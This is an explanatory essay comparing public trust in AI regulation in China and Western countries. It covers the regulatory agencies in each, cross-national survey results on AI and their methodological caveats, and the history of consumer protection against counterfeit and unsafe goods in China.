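# Public trust in how the state governs technology: China and Western countries compared

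## Trust, regulators and consumer protection: the background

Public trust in how a state governs technology is people's confidence that their government will make sensible rules for new products and enforce them. It is a form of political trust, which is confidence that a government or public body will act competently and in the public's interest. Artificial intelligence (AI) has drawn new attention to it because, in polls that ask the same questions in many countries, respondents in China are more positive about AI and the rules for it than those in the United States and most of Europe. These answers are hard to interpret, because a person asked about AI may be thinking of a chatbot, the company behind it, the agency that oversees it, or how life has gone over the past twenty years.

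"Western" here is shorthand for North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. These countries differ in their regulators, legal traditions and publics, so a gap between "China" and "the West" is often a gap between China and the particular Western countries a pollster included.

### Five attitudes that share one word

A headline about "trust in AI" may refer to any of five attitudes. Trust in AI itself is the belief that the systems work and are safe to rely on. Trust in the firms that sell AI is a judgement about those companies and their motives. Trust in the regulator is confidence that the state will make and enforce good rules for a technology. Satisfaction with existing rules is how people judge the laws already in force, and demand for regulation is the wish for more or stricter ones.

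Researchers increasingly distinguish trust in AI from trust in technology companies and in government. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed a World Values Survey question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and warned that trust in an AI system's competence, in technology companies and in government regulators are not interchangeable. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) measured Americans' trust in government, AI companies and AI technologies separately, and treated support for slowing or banning AI as another separate question.

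An invented respondent shows why the separation matters. Ruth is a bookkeeper in Ohio who uses a chatbot every working day.

| What the question is about | Ruth's answer | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | High trust | The chatbot is nearly always right about her spreadsheets |
| The firms that sell them | Low trust | She expects them to sell her data if it pays |
| The regulator | Low trust | She thinks officials do not understand AI and give way to lobbyists |
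| Existing rules | Dissatisfied | She cannot name one that protects her |
| More regulation | Strongly in favour | She wants somebody to restrain the firms |

Ruth is consistent, but a pollster who asks only whether she trusts AI will count her as an enthusiast, and one who asks whether she trusts the government to regulate it will count her as a sceptic. A third, who asks whether she wants stricter rules, might conclude that she looks to the state for protection. Comparisons between countries go wrong in the same way when a commentator sets a Chinese answer to one of these questions beside an American answer to another.

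Demand for regulation is the hardest of the five to interpret. People may want no new rules because they are satisfied with the present ones, because they trust the firms, or because they have given up on the state. They may strongly want new rules because they trust the regulator to handle them well, or because they fear companies so much that even a poor regulator seems better than none. Bullock and colleagues expected trust in government to raise support for AI regulation and trust in AI companies to lower it. Ruth fits the second expectation but not the first.

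People can view AI favourably without trusting their government. Flanders and Nungsari describe two pathways to a favourable view, which a single question about whether AI is good or bad cannot distinguish. On the stewardship pathway, people welcome AI because they trust legitimate institutions to steer it. On the substitution pathway, they welcome it because they distrust the humans now in charge and imagine a machine as the cleaner alternative.

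### Who governs technology in China

The Chinese Communist Party stands above the government at every level. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, real political power lies with the Party, which exercises it through direct reporting lines or Party committees inside state bodies. The Politburo and its Standing Committee, with Xi Jinping at the centre, set the direction. The State Council, China's cabinet, then turns that direction into policies and measurable targets (Cheng and Lim, 2025, *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*). Ministries and agencies write almost all of the binding rules on AI.

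The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, is the most important agency for technology. It is also the office of a Party commission on cyberspace, which Xi once chaired and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. The CAC began as a manager of online content. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces how it added cybersecurity, data and algorithms to its remit between 2020 and 2022, during the platform campaign, a run of state measures against large technology firms. Sheehan writes that for most of the past five years, the CAC's main concern about AI was political. It wanted to keep algorithms and chatbots from disrupting the existing controls on what people read online. It turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents only in the last two years or so. A Chinese respondent who approves of "the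 rules for AI" could therefore be thinking of censorship, protection against fraud, or both.

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), created in 2018 by a merger of older agencies, enforces consumer and competition law, oversees food and product safety, and issues national standards. It also issued the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms jointly with the CAC and the ministries for industry and for public security. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, appears to coordinate AI policy among the ministries, though Sheehan cautions that Beijing never made this role public and that it is unclear how it works.

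Much of the contact that citizens and firms have with the state is local. Companies file their algorithms with the central CAC, but providers of generative AI services must also file with its provincial offices, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Cities also enforce the rules. *China TMT* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, reports special enforcement actions by the Shanghai CAC against breaches in generative AI. The same local governments offer the industry subsidies, tax breaks and grants, and Cheng and Lim argue that they steer AI firms more with money than with orders. "The government" is therefore an imprecise phrase in a Chinese questionnaire. Political scientists use the term "central–local trust gap" for the pattern of people trusting the central government more than the local ones they deal with.

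China's consumer associations act as intermediaries between the state and consumers. The China Consumers Association dates from 1984 and has 3,279 local associations, according to Consumers International's *China Consumers Association (CCA)*. The associations take complaints, mediate between buyers and sellers, compare products and criticise offenders in the press. In the first half of 2026 they received 985,928 complaints and resolved 567,926, according to *2026年上半年全国消协组织受理投诉情况分析显示——AI客服成消费投诉新热点* (2026), an article on complaints about AI customer service in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报).

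These associations are tied to the state and are not independent pressure groups. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that monitors law and rights there, calls the national association a "government-sponsored NGO" in *Amendments to Consumer Protection Law Allows for Public Interest Lawsuits With Limitations* (2014). According to Xu's *Revised consumer law to strengthen association* (2013), a 2013 revision of the consumer law made governments at each level responsible for funding the associations in their area and ended the associations' right to take public donations. The revision also let the national and provincial associations sue on behalf of large numbers of consumers. During the drafting, some legislators worried that state money would create conflicts of interest in court, and some wanted other organisations to have the same right to sue. New regulations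 that took effect in July 2024 strengthened the associations' position in such suits, according to Caixin Global's *China adds teeth to consumer protection law* (2024).

Consumer associations in China and consumer advice centres in Germany both rely largely on public money, whereas Consumer Reports in the United States depends on subscribers and donors. But the Chinese arrangement makes it hard to tell which institution people trust. A shopper who gets a refund with an association's help may credit the association or the state, or may not distinguish between them.

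### Who governs it in the United States and the European Union

The United States has no equivalent of the CAC. Congress legislates, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the general consumer protection and competition agency, pursues unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, including AI. Specialised agencies deal with AI in their own fields, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices. States also pass their own laws, and their attorneys general sue companies under them. California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models, has been in force since January 2026 and carries penalties of up to $1 million (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). An American asked about "the government" might be thinking of the president, Congress, the FTC or their state government, and the answer may change with the party in power.

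In the European Union, the European Commission proposes laws, the European Parliament and the Council of member governments adopt them, and national authorities do most of the enforcing. The AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI by risk and prohibits a few, including manipulative systems and the untargeted scraping of facial images. An AI Office inside the Commission supervises general-purpose models, authorities in each member state handle most other systems, and separate data protection authorities enforce privacy law. The Act is taking effect in stages, and Mills reports that its transparency duties began to apply in August 2026 but that an amending package adopted in July moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Europeans who rate the "existing rules" on AI in 2026 are therefore rating a law that does not yet fully apply. Britain, Switzerland, Canada, Australia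 and New Zealand have their own regulators outside both systems.

Commentators often describe China's approach as state-driven, America's as market-driven and Europe's as rights-driven. Chen and Xu, in *State, society, and market*, dispute the description of China. Using case studies of content rules and of measures to protect minors from addiction, they argue that companies and social expectations help shape Chinese AI governance alongside the state. The three labels also leave out how much China, America and Europe have in common in protecting buyers.

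### Three routes of consumer protection

A society can protect consumers through information and choice. The law requires sellers to state prices, ingredients and risks truthfully, buyers compare products, and bad sellers lose customers. Officials mainly have to police false claims and keep markets open to competitors. This approach depends on buyers being able to judge what sellers tell them. They can tell that a phone is slow, but they cannot taste pesticide residue or see where an app sends their data.

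Courts impose liability after harm has occurred. An injured customer sues and the court awards damages, and the prospect of paying them gives other firms a reason to take care beforehand. Under strict liability, the customer must prove only a defect and the resulting harm, while under a fault rule the customer must also show that the firm behaved wrongly. China's Supreme People's Court has taken the fault-based approach to generative AI software, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. Few people will go to court over a small loss, such as a faulty kettle, so legislators allow group lawsuits or damages larger than the loss.

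Under direct state intervention, officials license, inspect, set standards, order recalls, impose fines and close businesses, rather than relying on customers to choose well or sue. They can prevent harm and protect people who would never hire a lawyer. But they can also be slow, corrupt or wrong, and their rules can keep useful products off the market.

The routes to consumer protection depend on different kinds of trust. A shopper who relies on information and choice needs confidence mainly in the label and in her own judgement, while a claimant needs confidence in judges. Direct intervention requires confidence in the regulator itself, which is why so much of the argument about China is about direct intervention.

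Every system mixes the three. China's first national consumer statute, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Law on Protecting Consumers' Rights and Interests* (1993), gave buyers rights to correct information and free choice, and entitled victims of fraud to double what they had paid. Officials could fine offenders up to five times their illegal earnings or revoke their licences. Buyers could settle disputes through talks with the seller, mediation by a consumer association, a petition to officials, arbitration or a lawsuit. China Justice Observer's *Law on Protection of Consumer Rights and Interests of China (2013)* summarises the 2013 revision, which added a right to return most online purchases within seven days and set extra damages for fraud at three times the price, with a minimum of 500 yuan. Americans read nutrition labels, sue manufacturers and buy medicines that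 a federal agency had to approve before sale. EU law combines a fourteen-day right to cancel online purchases with strict liability for defective products and the bans in the AI Act.

A single complaint can involve several routes to consumer protection. 经济日报 reports that Gong, a Chinese buyer, relied on an answer from a used-car app's AI assistant that the price of 28,700 yuan included the transfer fee. Gong paid a deposit, and a salesperson then asked for 1,000 yuan more. Gong had a right to correct information. An official of the China Consumers Association argued that an AI assistant's output is part of the service of the business that deploys it, so the business cannot simply blame the machine. SAMR also issued a national standard, in force since September 2026, that requires platforms to give customers a clear way to get past such an assistant and reach a human.

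### Rival explanations and open disputes

There are several explanations for why Chinese respondents sound more content. One is that people lived through counterfeit goods and unsafe food, saw the state step in, and came to trust it with new technology too. Another is that people whose lives improved as markets expanded think well of both technology and the government that oversaw the growth. This second explanation appeals to holders of the market-focused view, who believe that competition, choice, information and liability protect consumers best and who judge state intervention mainly by how much it hinders innovation and investment. Other scholars hold that schooling, state media and censorship instil trust, whatever the regulator's record. Americans and Europeans may also have reasons in their own history to want regulation but doubt regulators, which would contribute to the gap.

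The explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different patterns of trust. If consumer protection produced the trust, trust should be strongest where people noticed enforcement. If economic growth produced it, trust should weaken when incomes stall. If teaching produced it, trust should vary with what people studied and were allowed to read.

Three disputes complicate any such test. First, some researchers doubt that the answers are sincere, because respondents in a one-party state may censor themselves to avoid punishment or disapproval. To the extent that they do, self-censorship explains part of the gap. Second, researchers disagree over whether harm followed by state action builds trust at all. A food scandal that ends in arrests shows that inspectors failed as well as that the state can act, and people could remember either one longer. Third, the answers may not be about regulators.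 Someone who likes what AI does for them and has never thought about the CAC may still tell a pollster that the rules are fine.

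## What cross-national surveys find about trust in AI and its regulation

Pollsters have often asked people in China about AI, and the results are strong evidence that Chinese respondents like it more than most Western respondents do. The evidence that they are also more satisfied with the safeguards around it is weaker. It is much less clear how far Chinese and Western respondents differ in trusting their own governments to regulate AI. Pollsters have asked about this in dozens of countries, but the best-known surveys that include the question have no published answers to it from China.

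### Attitudes to AI and to the firms that use it

The most detailed recent comparison is the annual AI Monitor from the market research company Ipsos (2026), which surveyed 23,532 adults online in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. It sampled about 1,000 people each in mainland China, the United States and other large markets, and 500 each in places such as Singapore and Indonesia. In China, 85% agreed that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38% in the United States. Similarly, 73% in China and 34% in the United States agreed that companies using AI will protect their personal data. Ipsos puts the precision of a sample of 1,000 at plus or minus 3.5 points, so chance cannot explain gaps of 47 and 39 points.

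The table shows the percentage of people in each of ten countries who gave each answer. The last column comes from a different kind of question, in which people chose between better, worse and the same.

| Country | More benefits than drawbacks | AI products make me nervous | Firms will protect my data | Products should have to disclose AI use | AI will make my country's economy better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
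| China | 85 | 40 | 73 | 86 | 77 |
| India | 80 | 63 | 74 | 83 | 65 |
| Indonesia | 77 | 43 | 58 | 91 | 38 |
| Singapore | 68 | 58 | 52 | 80 | 39 |
| South Korea | 67 | 40 | 36 | 84 | 39 |
| Italy | 53 | 45 | 61 | 77 | 21 |
| Britain | 38 | 62 | 37 | 85 | 18 |
| United States | 38 | 64 | 34 | 82 | 24 |
| Germany | 37 | 41 | 42 | 75 | 21 |
| Canada | 34 | 67 | 27 | 83 | 14 |

Chinese and American respondents are almost equally likely to support a duty to disclose, although Chinese respondents are twice as likely to trust firms. The disclosure column measures demand for regulation because a duty to disclose is a rule.

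Countries with similar levels of nervousness about AI can differ widely in enthusiasm. Germans are about as nervous as Chinese respondents, but only 37% of Germans say AI products excite them, compared with 83% in China. Indians are about as nervous as Americans, and 79% of Indians are excited. Chinese respondents' positive answers do not seem to rest on a belief that AI is harmless, since 52% of Chinese workers think AI is likely to replace their current job within five years, compared with 25% of American workers.

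Edelman, a public relations firm, found a wider gap when it asked more bluntly whether people trusted AI. In its November 2025 poll, 87% of respondents in China said they did, compared with 32% in the United States. Edelman also publishes the annual Trust Barometer, most recently for 2026, which asks whether people trust government, business, the media and non-governmental organisations to do what is right. Its question about government measures general political trust, so a Chinese respondent could rate the government highly for its railways or policing without having any opinion on how it handles chatbots.

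Positive feelings about AI are also common well beyond China. They outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), adds that people in Western countries express high levels of worry. The Western answers may need explaining at least as much as the Chinese ones.

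### The missing Chinese answer

A 2025 Ipsos survey came closest to measuring trust in the regulator. Between 21 March and 4 April, it asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes the results. Trust was lowest in the United States, at 31%, and highest in Singapore, at 81%, with an average of 54%.

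The chart of those results has no bar for China, although Ipsos did collect data there in 2025. Stanford HAI notes that Ipsos supplied it with Chinese figures that may not appear in Ipsos's own reports. It prints some of them, such as the 78% who expected AI to reduce the time they need to get things done, but none on trust in government. The 2026 Monitor has no question on trusting the government to regulate AI.

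Two other Chinese answers are missing from the 2026 Monitor. Ipsos asked how comfortable people would be with AI doing 13 tasks. It reports Chinese answers on taking restaurant orders, screening job applicants, writing news stories and targeting disinformation campaigns, but not on making political advertisements with realistic generated video or helping the country achieve its security and defence goals. For both of these, Ipsos lists 31 countries instead of 32 and gives no reason. The published Chinese data are therefore mostly about AI as a product.

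In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center (2025), an American research institute funded mainly by The Pew Charitable Trusts, also asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI. The survey covered ten European countries, the United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil, Argentina, Australia, India, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Turkey, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, but not China. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55% trusted their own country and 32% did not.

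Pew published another, larger survey on the subject in September 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Silver, Wike, Fagan and Lippert, 2026) covers 37 countries. *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that more than 50,000 people were interviewed between February and June. The Pew report has a chapter on whether people trust China, the United States or the EU to regulate AI, but none on trust in one's own country. The News International article quotes no answers from China.

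Of the surveys that interviewed people in China, the one by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG deals most directly with rules. It surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries. In China, 69% said current safeguards were sufficient, compared with 43% across all the countries. This satisfaction with existing rules may reflect good experiences with AI as much as any view of the regulator. AI use is high in China. Stanford HAI reports from the same survey that more than 80% of employees there said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe.

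### Why American trust came out at both 31% and 44%

Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate it effectively and 47% did not. Differences in wording are a more likely explanation for the gap than a change in public mood, because both organisations interviewed in spring 2025.

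Ipsos asked about "government", whereas Pew asked about the United States, the EU and China in the same survey. People may think better of their country than of its government. Ipsos also asked about regulating "responsibly" and Pew about regulating "effectively", which can produce different answers because someone may expect officials to enforce their rules and still expect the rules to favour the wrong people.

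The answer options matter too. Pew asked people how much trust they had and counted "a lot" and "some" together, so someone with mild confidence and many doubts counts as trusting. The same person might well disagree with an unqualified statement of trust, which is what most of the Monitor's items use.

The same difference appears in other countries, as it should if wording is the cause. Ipsos found trust of 49% in Germany, 48% in the Netherlands and 46% in Australia, while Poushter and colleagues at Pew found about two-thirds or more in all three. The samples may also contribute, because Pew draws its respondents at random, whereas Ipsos uses an online panel, a pool of people recruited to answer internet surveys.

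Each American figure is useful mainly for comparison with other countries' answers to the same question, and neither is the true level of trust. Comparing Ipsos's 31% with a Chinese result from a softer question would add about 13 points to the gap through wording alone. Whether Americans trust their government least also depends on the survey. They did among Ipsos's 30 countries, but Pew included Greece, where only 22% trusted their country to regulate AI.

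Pew's American figure also depends on who holds office. In spring 2025, under a Republican president, 54% of Republicans and people leaning Republican trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic. Poushter and colleagues found that supporters of the governing party were more trusting in most of the countries they surveyed. Some of the distrust of regulators recorded in Western polls is opposition to the government of the day.

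### Differences within the West and within Asia

Western countries differ widely on the Ipsos question about trusting one's own government. The share expressing trust is 31% in the United States, 39% in Britain, 40% in Canada, 42% in France, 50% in Italy, and 55% in Spain and Switzerland. The 24-point gap between the United States and Switzerland is almost as large as the 26-point gap between Switzerland and Singapore. In 2026, 61% of respondents in Italy and 26% in France trusted firms to protect personal data, a 35-point gap nearly as large as the one between China and the United States.

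Worry about AI is highest in the English-speaking countries. In Ipsos's 2026 results, between 62% and 67% of people in Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United States, Ireland and Britain said AI products made them nervous, compared with 49% in France, 47% in the Netherlands and 41% in Germany. Comparisons of China with the United States therefore use one of the most anxious Western publics. The ranking differs between surveys, though. Italians are less nervous than average in the Ipsos data, but Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that in Pew's survey only Italy matched the American share of people more concerned than excited about AI.

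Europeans can also judge both their national government and the EU. About seven in ten people in Germany and the Netherlands trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with only around four in ten in Greece and Italy. Trust also differed by party support. Among Germans, 43% of those who support the far-right party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of everyone else. A figure for European trust in the regulator therefore depends on which level of government, country and political group it covers.

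Trust is also high in several other Asian countries. Ipsos found that 81% of respondents in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia, 73% in Malaysia, 70% in Thailand and 65% in India trusted their governments to regulate AI responsibly. Pew's figure for India was higher, at 89%, including 71% who had a lot of trust. India and Indonesia hold competitive national elections, and neither went through China's platform campaign. Any explanation of Chinese trust based entirely on one-party rule, or entirely on Chinese enforcement, has to account for the high trust in countries without them.

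This is not simply an Asian outlook either, since trust in government on the same question was 32% in Japan and 46% in South Korea. In 2026, 74% of South Koreans said AI products excited them, but only 36% trusted firms with their data. Chinese enthusiasm for AI therefore cannot substitute for the missing data on whether people in China trust the regulator.

### Who answers an online survey

Ipsos considers its samples in the United States, Germany, France, Britain and most other Western countries representative of adults under 75. It warns that its samples in mainland China, India, Indonesia, Singapore and 11 other countries are more urban, more educated or more affluent than the general population, and should be read as the views of its more "connected" members. The thousand Chinese respondents are unlikely to include, for example, older farmers who seldom go online. Ipsos weights the data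 to match each country's census profile, but weighting only changes how much each respondent's answers count, so it cannot make up for the missing opinions of people the panel never reached.

The bias probably makes China look more positive about AI than it is. Across the 32 countries, people with higher incomes were the least nervous about AI and the most positive, so a panel that over-represents them will overstate enthusiasm.

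If the Chinese panel represented only 70% of adults, a hypothetical figure, and the other 30% saw AI exactly as Americans do, the national share who see more benefits than drawbacks would be 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 38, or about 71%. If nobody in the missing 30% agreed, it would still be about 60%. For this kind of bias to bring China down to the American 38%, the panel would have to represent less than half of adults, and nobody outside it could agree. Panel bias could therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

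Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The Melbourne and KPMG survey was also online, and Stanford HAI reports that its differences between countries held after controlling for age and education. This is not conclusive, since people of the same age and education may still differ in income, location and willingness to join a panel. In South Korea, where Ipsos treats its sample as representative, 67% of people see more benefits than drawbacks, a far higher share than in any large Western country.

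### The habit of agreeing

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence, or agreement bias. If this habit is stronger in one country than another, a survey of agree-or-disagree statements will produce a gap between the two even where opinions are the same.

The 2026 Monitor contains signs of it. In China, 79% agreed that they do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway, the highest share in any country. Yet 52% also agreed that they trust AI tools and so do not check their work. Because the shares add up to 131%, at least 31% of Chinese respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two are in tension but do not strictly contradict each other, since a person may trust a tool for a recipe and not for a tax return. In the United States the shares were 49% and 23%, so it is possible that no one agreed with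 both.

Ipsos asked whether people trust AI not to discriminate and whether they trust other people not to. In China, 80% trusted AI and 69% trusted people, compared with 41% and 38% in the United States. The gap between the countries is 39 points for AI and 31 points for people, so most of it is not specific to AI. Either Chinese respondents are more trusting in general or they are more inclined to agree with survey statements, and these two questions are not enough to tell which.

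However, agreement bias cannot fully explain the Chinese responses. People who tend to agree with survey statements would also agree that AI makes them nervous, but 58% of Chinese respondents disagreed. Agreement bias fits the Indian responses better, since 63% of respondents there agreed that AI makes them nervous and 79% agreed that it excites them.

The question about the economy is the most useful test of whether a habit of agreeing with statements explains China's lead, because it asks people to choose between better, worse and the same. China leads the United States by 53 points on this question and by 47 on benefits and drawbacks. Indonesia trails China by only eight points on benefits and drawbacks, but by 39 on the economy. The two questions differ in subject as well as format, so the comparison is not clean. Still, a habit of agreeing alone would not produce China's lead on the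 economy question.

The format cannot rule out self-censorship or a preference for cheerful answers, either of which would affect a question about the national economy as much as a statement about AI. A conjoint experiment avoids respondents' habit of agreeing with statements by making them choose between hypothetical proposals, and researchers have run one on AI regulation in seven countries.

### How other publics rate China as a regulator

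Pew's figures on trust in China's regulation of AI come from people in other countries. Across the 25 countries surveyed in 2025, a median of 27% trusted China to regulate AI effectively and 60% did not. For the United States, the medians were 37% who trusted it and 48% who did not, and for the EU they were 53% and 34%. Only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese trusted China. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China than did not.

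A year later, the order seemed to have reversed. Across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, against 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU, according to The News International. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN also reported this result in *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI in Pew's latest survey* (2026), but gave the number of countries and regions as 12.

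The two medians, 27% and 43%, come from different sets of countries, so the difference between them does not measure a change in opinion alone. The News International names Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem as places where China came first, and Pew did not survey any of them in 2025. Ten of the 25 countries in that year's survey were European, and majorities in eight of those ten had little or no trust in China on AI. Opinion may also have shifted. Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, said that favourable views of China had climbed in many middle-income countries over the past year.

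Few people outside China have dealt with its Cyberspace Administration, and their trust in China to regulate AI follows their opinion of the country. In Turkey, 55% of people with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 21% of those with an unfavourable view. Trust also varies with age. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 trusted China to regulate AI, compared with only 21% of those aged 50 and over. People can also admire Chinese technology without trusting it. In a 2026 poll, the research firm Public First asked about AI models rather than regulators. China ranked first for perceived AI capability but not for trust, with many people expressing either strong trust or strong distrust, The Next Web reports.

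### What each survey asked and what it can show

| Survey | Countries and method | Question that matters here | Chinese answers | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2026 | 32, online panels | Benefits and drawbacks of AI; trust in firms with personal data | Yes: 85% and 73% | Attitudes to AI and to firms, among connected Chinese adults |
| Ipsos, 2025, in Stanford HAI | 30, online panels | Trust in one's own government to regulate AI responsibly | None published | Differences among Western countries, and between them and other Asian ones |
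| Edelman, November 2025 | Several, including China and the United States | Trust in AI | Yes: 87% | A general attitude to AI |
| Edelman Trust Barometer, 2026 | Many, including China; online | Trust in institutions to do what is right | Yes | Political trust in general, with no link to technology |
| Melbourne and KPMG, in Stanford HAI | 47, online | Whether current safeguards are sufficient | Yes: 69% | Satisfaction with existing rules, whatever its cause |
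| Poushter and colleagues for Pew, 2025 | 25, random samples | Trust in one's own country to regulate AI | None: no interviews in China | How trust varies with party and with excitement about AI |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | The same 25 | Trust in China, the United States and the EU to regulate AI | None: no interviews in China | How foreigners see China as a regulator |
| Lippert and colleagues for Pew, 2026 | 37 in all; the regulation question in fewer | The same three powers | None reported | How foreigners see China, in a different set of countries |

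## The case that state protection earned trust: counterfeit goods and unsafe food in China

One explanation for Chinese confidence in the rules on AI is what shoppers experienced decades earlier. As China moved from a planned economy to markets, some sellers sold fake goods, exploding appliances and adulterated food, and the central government punished them. People who lived through this would expect a new technology to bring new scams, but they would also expect Beijing to deal with them.

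The central idea comes from *The Consumer Citizen in Contemporary China* (Hooper, 2005), which found that shoppers were asserting their rights against the market, with the state's encouragement. Much of the debate about rights in China had concerned citizens asserting themselves against the state. Hooper did not measure trust, so the claim that this experience produced trust is an inference from her work.

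One Ipsos result seems to contradict the explanation, which assumes that people in China see firms as the threat. In China, 73% of respondents trusted that firms using AI would protect their data. They may trust firms because they believe the state is watching those firms, but Ipsos did not ask for reasons, so its data cannot show whether this is true.

### Fakes and dangerous goods

According to Hooper, consumers complained about refrigerators and washing machines in the mid-1980s, and about microwaves, air conditioners and video recorders in the 1990s. Some products were lethal. In 1995 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, began printing the ten worst consumer cases of the previous year. The first list included liquor diluted with methanol that poisoned dozens of people in Sichuan, gas cookers from Henan that exploded in use, and contaminated soy milk that affected 1,300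 primary school pupils in Jiangsu. In 1998 more than half of people said they had suffered some consumer abuse in the past year.

The government had its own reasons to act, because fakes damaged the reputation of Chinese products and angered the foreign companies whose brands were copied. The government ran a series of "fighting fakes" campaigns, with raids on hidden cigarette and liquor factories and bonfires of seized goods, often on 15 March, World Consumer Rights Day. Counterfeiting continued, and Premier Zhu Rongji admitted in 2002 that the campaigns had achieved little. Hooper describes local officials who took bribes to ignore the factories or warned the owners before a raid. A shopper could conclude from this that the state was weak, or that Beijing was trying and local officials were obstructing it. This explanation of trust holds only if most people drew the second conclusion.

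### Complaints to the association

Through the China Consumers Association, the state visibly sided with shoppers. The association's first two presidents were also vice-presidents of the State Administration for Industry and Commerce, then the market regulator. Complaints to the association rose from 8,041 in 1985, its first full year, to 284,811 in 1990 and more than 700,000 in 2000. By its own account, it handled 5.7 million complaints over those years, succeeded in more than 90% of them and won over 3 billion yuan for consumers. The average of a little over 500 yuan per complaint was a noticeable sum for a household in the 1990s. But these figures leave out people who never complained. In the mid to late 1990s, 60–70% of those who felt cheated said they would not bother to do anything about it.

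City dwellers knew about the consumer law and cared about it. In a 1998 survey of seven cities, 90% had heard of it, compared with 55% in a survey of rural consumers at about the same time. When a research company asked people in ten cities in 1997 which laws mattered most, 29% named the consumer law, 25% the labour law and 19% the criminal law. If protection built trust, it should have built more in cities, where many of the Chinese respondents in online panels live.

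People also seem to have seen the association as part of the government. Zhou (2026), in *Consumer Protection in Transition*, notes that the state pays the association's officials, and that aggrieved consumers connect it so closely with the government that they overestimate its authority. The state would then get credit for refunds and blame for failed complaints. Hooper also found growing doubts about the association's integrity, because local firms helped to fund it. Zhou writes that government support for consumer organisations remained inadequate even after the law was revised in 2013.

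### Wang Hai and the buyers who sued for a living

*Claiming Compensation* (Li, 2014) recounts how Wang Hai, a 22-year-old salesman from Shandong who was studying law in his spare time, noticed in 1995 that he could make money from the double refund for fraud in the 1993 consumer law. Wang had paid about $20 for Sony headphones that turned out to be fake. He went back for ten more and took his case to Beijing's market regulator, and Beech (2013) reports that he received double his money. Someone who knowingly pays 100 yuan for a fake and gets 200 back earns 100 yuan, so the law in effect paid private citizens to do an inspector's work.

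Judges disagreed about whether such a person was a consumer. Between August and October 1996, Wang bought 23 smuggled Sony cordless phones from shopping malls in Tianjin and sued the malls in several courts. He won a case over five of the phones and lost a later one over two. The court that ruled against him reasoned that nobody buys 23 phones in under 40 days for his own daily needs, and that Wang had known they were illegal (Beijing Review, 2014). In 2013 the Supreme People's Court protected people who knowingly buy bad food and medicine, but *Authorities warn against abuse of consumer complaint system* (Cao, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the same court, the national prosecutors and the market regulator jointly warned against malicious claims. The number of fake-hunters has surged with livestream shopping, and Caixin's *Some of China’s Legion of Knockoff-Busters Turn to Extortion*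 (2024) describes worries that some of them extort money from businesses.

Wang's career supports the explanation only in part. Officials embraced him for a time. The association's secretary-general said on national television in 1999 that Wang worked both for society and for himself, and Shi, in *How Consumer Entrepreneurs Attain Political Legitimacy for Their Emerging Industry*, shows that fake-hunters won acceptance by describing their work in the state's own political language. A viewer could easily have seen Wang as an ally of the government. But Wang himself told China Daily that fighting fakes "has nothing to do with justice" and is noble only because it pays. He also told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site, that the government lacked the manpower to crack down on fakes properly. Someone who holds the market-focused view could also cite Wang as proof that damages and self-interest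 protect buyers where inspectors do not.

### The 15 March television programme

Every 15 March since 1991, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) has aired an evening programme naming companies that cheat their customers. CCTV makes the programme, usually called the 315 Gala, with the market regulator, the medicines regulator and the China Consumers Association, according to Asia Business Daily's *‘Chinese Companies Hit List’ 3·15 Wan Hui, Reported for Illegal Beauty Practices*. *Why Companies in China Fear the World Consumer Rights Day* (Li and Tian, 2015) lists McDonald's, Starbucks and Apple among its past targets. Apple apologised in 2013 after the programme criticised its after-sales service in China. Fortune (2017) quotes the head of an independent consumer watchdog in Shanghai saying that nearly all big corporations keep publicity teams ready for the night.

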